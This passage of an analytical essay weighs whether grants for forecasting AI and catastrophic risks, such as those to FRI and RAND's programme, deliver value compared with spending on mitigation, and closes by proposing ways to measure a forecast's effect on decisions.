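FRI's chief executive replied that forecasts had influenced important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. FRI had worked with AI companies on their policies for handling dangerous capabilities, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. Its public evidence was mostly citations in newspapers and in reports such as Stanford's AI Index.

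In the reply, the chief executive admitted that forecasting had had far less impact than he had long hoped, and that he was unsure whether it would ever have enough. FRI had not yet identified which experts to trust about AI progress, and still struggled to match conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs. However, he thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and research groups such as GovAI, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure.

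That comparison sets a low standard, because he also said that most evaluations of such organisations had disappointed him. If think tanks can't show what they achieve either, a funder has a reason to doubt both. The critic's comparison sets too high a standard. A malaria charity can count bed nets and deaths, but nobody can count the epidemics that DNA screening prevented, so most spending on AI safety would fail the same test.

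Another participant observed that little remained of FRI's defence without the examples about AI, and argued that if forecasting is a branch of AI safety, its grants should have to be better than other AI safety grants. The chief executive largely agreed. He said a funder's AI grants should include some for measurement, since better measurements could improve its other choices.

### What anyone can check

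FRI's best public example concerns grants for AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. Participants in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity predicted that AI would soon get near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. FRI's chief executive says the tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better benchmarks, and that the funder told FRI this and cited the tournament when publicly explaining the request.

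This is evidence that a forecasting project influenced how a funder spent money. It is weaker evidence that the influence was valuable, since many AI researchers could have told the funder that the tests were getting too easy. The project's more original contribution was probably finding out what people disagreed about, though interviews might have done the same. The example also involves a forecast of capabilities, and the money went to more measurement, so it doesn't show that a forecast of a specific incident has led anyone to build a better defence.

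FRI may also have benefited from the result. Open Philanthropy gave FRI $100,000 to help build a test of AI forecasting. The grant came through a call for proposals on benchmarks for AI agents, possibly the one the tournament helped inspire. That wouldn't be improper, but it is a reason to want an outsider's view of how much the tournament mattered.

RAND (2024) gave more detail about its clients, describing forecasts of Russian disinformation in Germany, China's progress in making chip-manufacturing equipment, and security in Africa, among other topics. But the benefits were mostly still to come. One researcher said the results "will help inform proposed policy actions", and the team working on Africa planned to use its forecasts in future commentaries. None of the examples includes a decision that changed, though the overview came out only three months after RAND launched the programme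 under its own name, which was too early to expect much.

People in the dispute also pointed out that influence can do harm. One commenter thought AI companies' safety policies were so weak that FRI had little to be proud of, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of human extinction might have weakened them further. FRI's chief executive replied that its work with companies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts broadly agree. The virology test showed that both groups can be wrong together, so their agreement is only partly reassuring.

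Both sides had interests to declare. FRI's chief executive disclosed at the start that he had co-founded an organisation that relies heavily on the grants in question. The critic had made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets and would gain status if people thought forecasting was important, so the criticism went against that interest. But the critic had also argued publicly against the grants for years, and may have been reluctant to admit being wrong.

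The public can't judge FRI's strongest claims because the details are confidential. FRI says it has shown its case studies to its funders and asked them to assess the value. That provides some scrutiny, but a funder may want to believe its earlier grants succeeded. A participant who works on another forecasting platform suggested pooling the private examples and offered to describe some to an outside observer. An independent reviewer could then ask the officials involved what they would have done without the forecast, and publish a general verdict without naming anyone.

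### Whether forecasting takes money from mitigation

Forecasting and mitigation compete for some grants. Now that Coefficient Giving makes forecasting grants from its AI fund, a proposal to forecast cyberattacks may compete with a proposal to prevent them. One participant in the dispute thought this would make the forecasting grants better, because they would presumably have to meet the same standards as the fund's other grants.

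How much the competition matters depends on where the money would otherwise go. If the $15.9 million that the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave out in 2025 were spent on protection instead, it would add less than 3% to Britain's £415 million but more than double the AI Safety Fund. Forecasting grants can therefore displace a good deal of independent safety research, even though they hardly affect how much the world spends on protection.

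There is no sign that governments cut protection to pay for forecasts, or the reverse. British ministers could increase funding for both by spending less on chip design. Security spending also has purposes besides reducing risk, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents it partly as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

### Whether forecasting takes experts' time

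Estimating the risk of an epidemic takes time that biologists could spend preventing one, but an occasional survey takes little of it. FRI's panel on the laboratory trial included 47 virologists and biosecurity experts. If each spent a full day on the panel, the total was 47 working days, or about a fifth of one expert's year.

An organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey, and guessed that other people spent between 20 and 60 hours on it in total. He still considered running it a borderline decision. The survey was meant to show how fast AI was advancing compared with what people had expected, and who was predicting it best, not to inform any particular decision.

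The critic's estimate of thousands of person-years would be a much larger use of resources, but it is difficult to reconcile with the public records. If each of the 200,901 forecasts in RAND's archive took half an hour, the programme used about 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years. Even 1,000 person-years would require 20 programmes of that size. Forecasting sites such as Manifold and Metaculus have also taken up a lot of time, but many of their users forecast for fun and wouldn't otherwise have spent that time making hospitals safer.

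Large prizes are more likely to pull people away from mitigation. In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when very capable AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A critic argued that the prize would tempt researchers to analyse existing arguments instead of looking for ways to make AI safe. Someone replied that a good enough answer might persuade the fund to spend almost all its money on AI, which would do more for safety than a few researchers' time. Both arguments are reasonable, and the second is much stronger when the funder is rich and undecided.

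### Whether forecasting takes officials' attention

The worry that a named threat distracts people from others is mostly theoretical for AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials who receive forecasts prepare less well for other threats. Japan's experience with the Tokai forecast suggests that a forecast could either improve or weaken that preparation.

Actual incidents probably influence officials more than forecasts do. Britain announced its package two days after the PHP flaws forced governments to take websites offline. The Straits Times connects the package with months of growing concern about AI models that had caused security incidents during tests. The government must have been preparing its budget before the websites went down, so the PHP flaws can't explain the whole package. Still, if incidents prompt funding, a forecast may be most useful just after one, when officials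 have a budget and need to decide which defences to buy.

Forecasting could also lose officials' trust through its association with gambling. Officials increasingly cite prediction markets, which FRI's chief executive sees as an opportunity. Another participant, who had applied for a job at FRI, expected the markets to hurt forecasting's reputation, because the public may come to associate forecasts with sports betting and insider trading. A security agency that wants its warnings taken seriously may do better to keep them away from betting sites.

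### The next dollar

The next forecasting grant could return much more or much less per dollar than past grants have on average. Suppose the $100 million spent on forecasting so far has produced only $50 million in benefits, or 50 cents per dollar. If the next $100,000 helps a funder divide $20 million between two safeguards, and the better division achieves 5% more, it will produce $1 million in benefits, or $10 per dollar. Conversely, even if forecasting has been an excellent investment so far, the next grant could pay for a platform that duplicates existing ones.

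Even if the critic is right about past grants, some forecasts may still be worth funding. Those grants paid for methods and platforms that nobody has to pay for again, which also makes the critic's objection to funding more platforms stronger now than it was a few years ago. According to FRI's chief executive, prediction markets still give people little reason to answer questions about unlikely or distant events, or to explain their reasoning. Filling those gaps is a better use of a donor's money than building another platform.

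In its closed call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for forecasts that would guide action, and noted that a change in an election candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear implications for most people. Applicants could strengthen their case with evidence that decision-makers wanted the project, but this wasn't required. The funder also expected only a minority of projects to focus directly on global catastrophic risks. A stricter funder could require every applicant to name someone who has agreed to use the forecast, and the decision it might change.

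The value of the next dollar spent on mitigation also varies. Zaremba wants to concentrate on organisations that can't afford good cyber defences, where a small grant may fix an obvious weakness. The same grant would do much less at a large bank. If the OpenAI Foundation does spend billions on resilience, it will fund many of the best projects. Each further dollar for protection will then tend to achieve less, while advice on how to spend that money could become more valuable.

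The advice doesn't have to be very good to be worth buying. Forecasts that cost $500,000 would pay for themselves if they made $130 million of grants 0.4% more effective. If they have only a one-in-20 chance of changing anything, the improvement has to be about 8% when they do. That still sounds achievable, but the critic rightly distrusts this kind of calculation, because people are bad at estimating small percentages and almost any research looks worthwhile when a huge budget is multiplied by an invented percentage.

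A funder can replace the invented percentage with a measured one. The people in charge of a budget would write down how they plan to divide it before seeing a forecast, then record what they changed afterwards and why. If ten sets of forecasts in a row change nothing, the funder should stop buying them. A randomised trial would be better still. Some grant committees would receive forecasts and others would not, and independent experts would judge the resulting grants without knowing which committee made them. The participant who proposed pooling private examples knew of no randomised trials of this kind, but was working on one.
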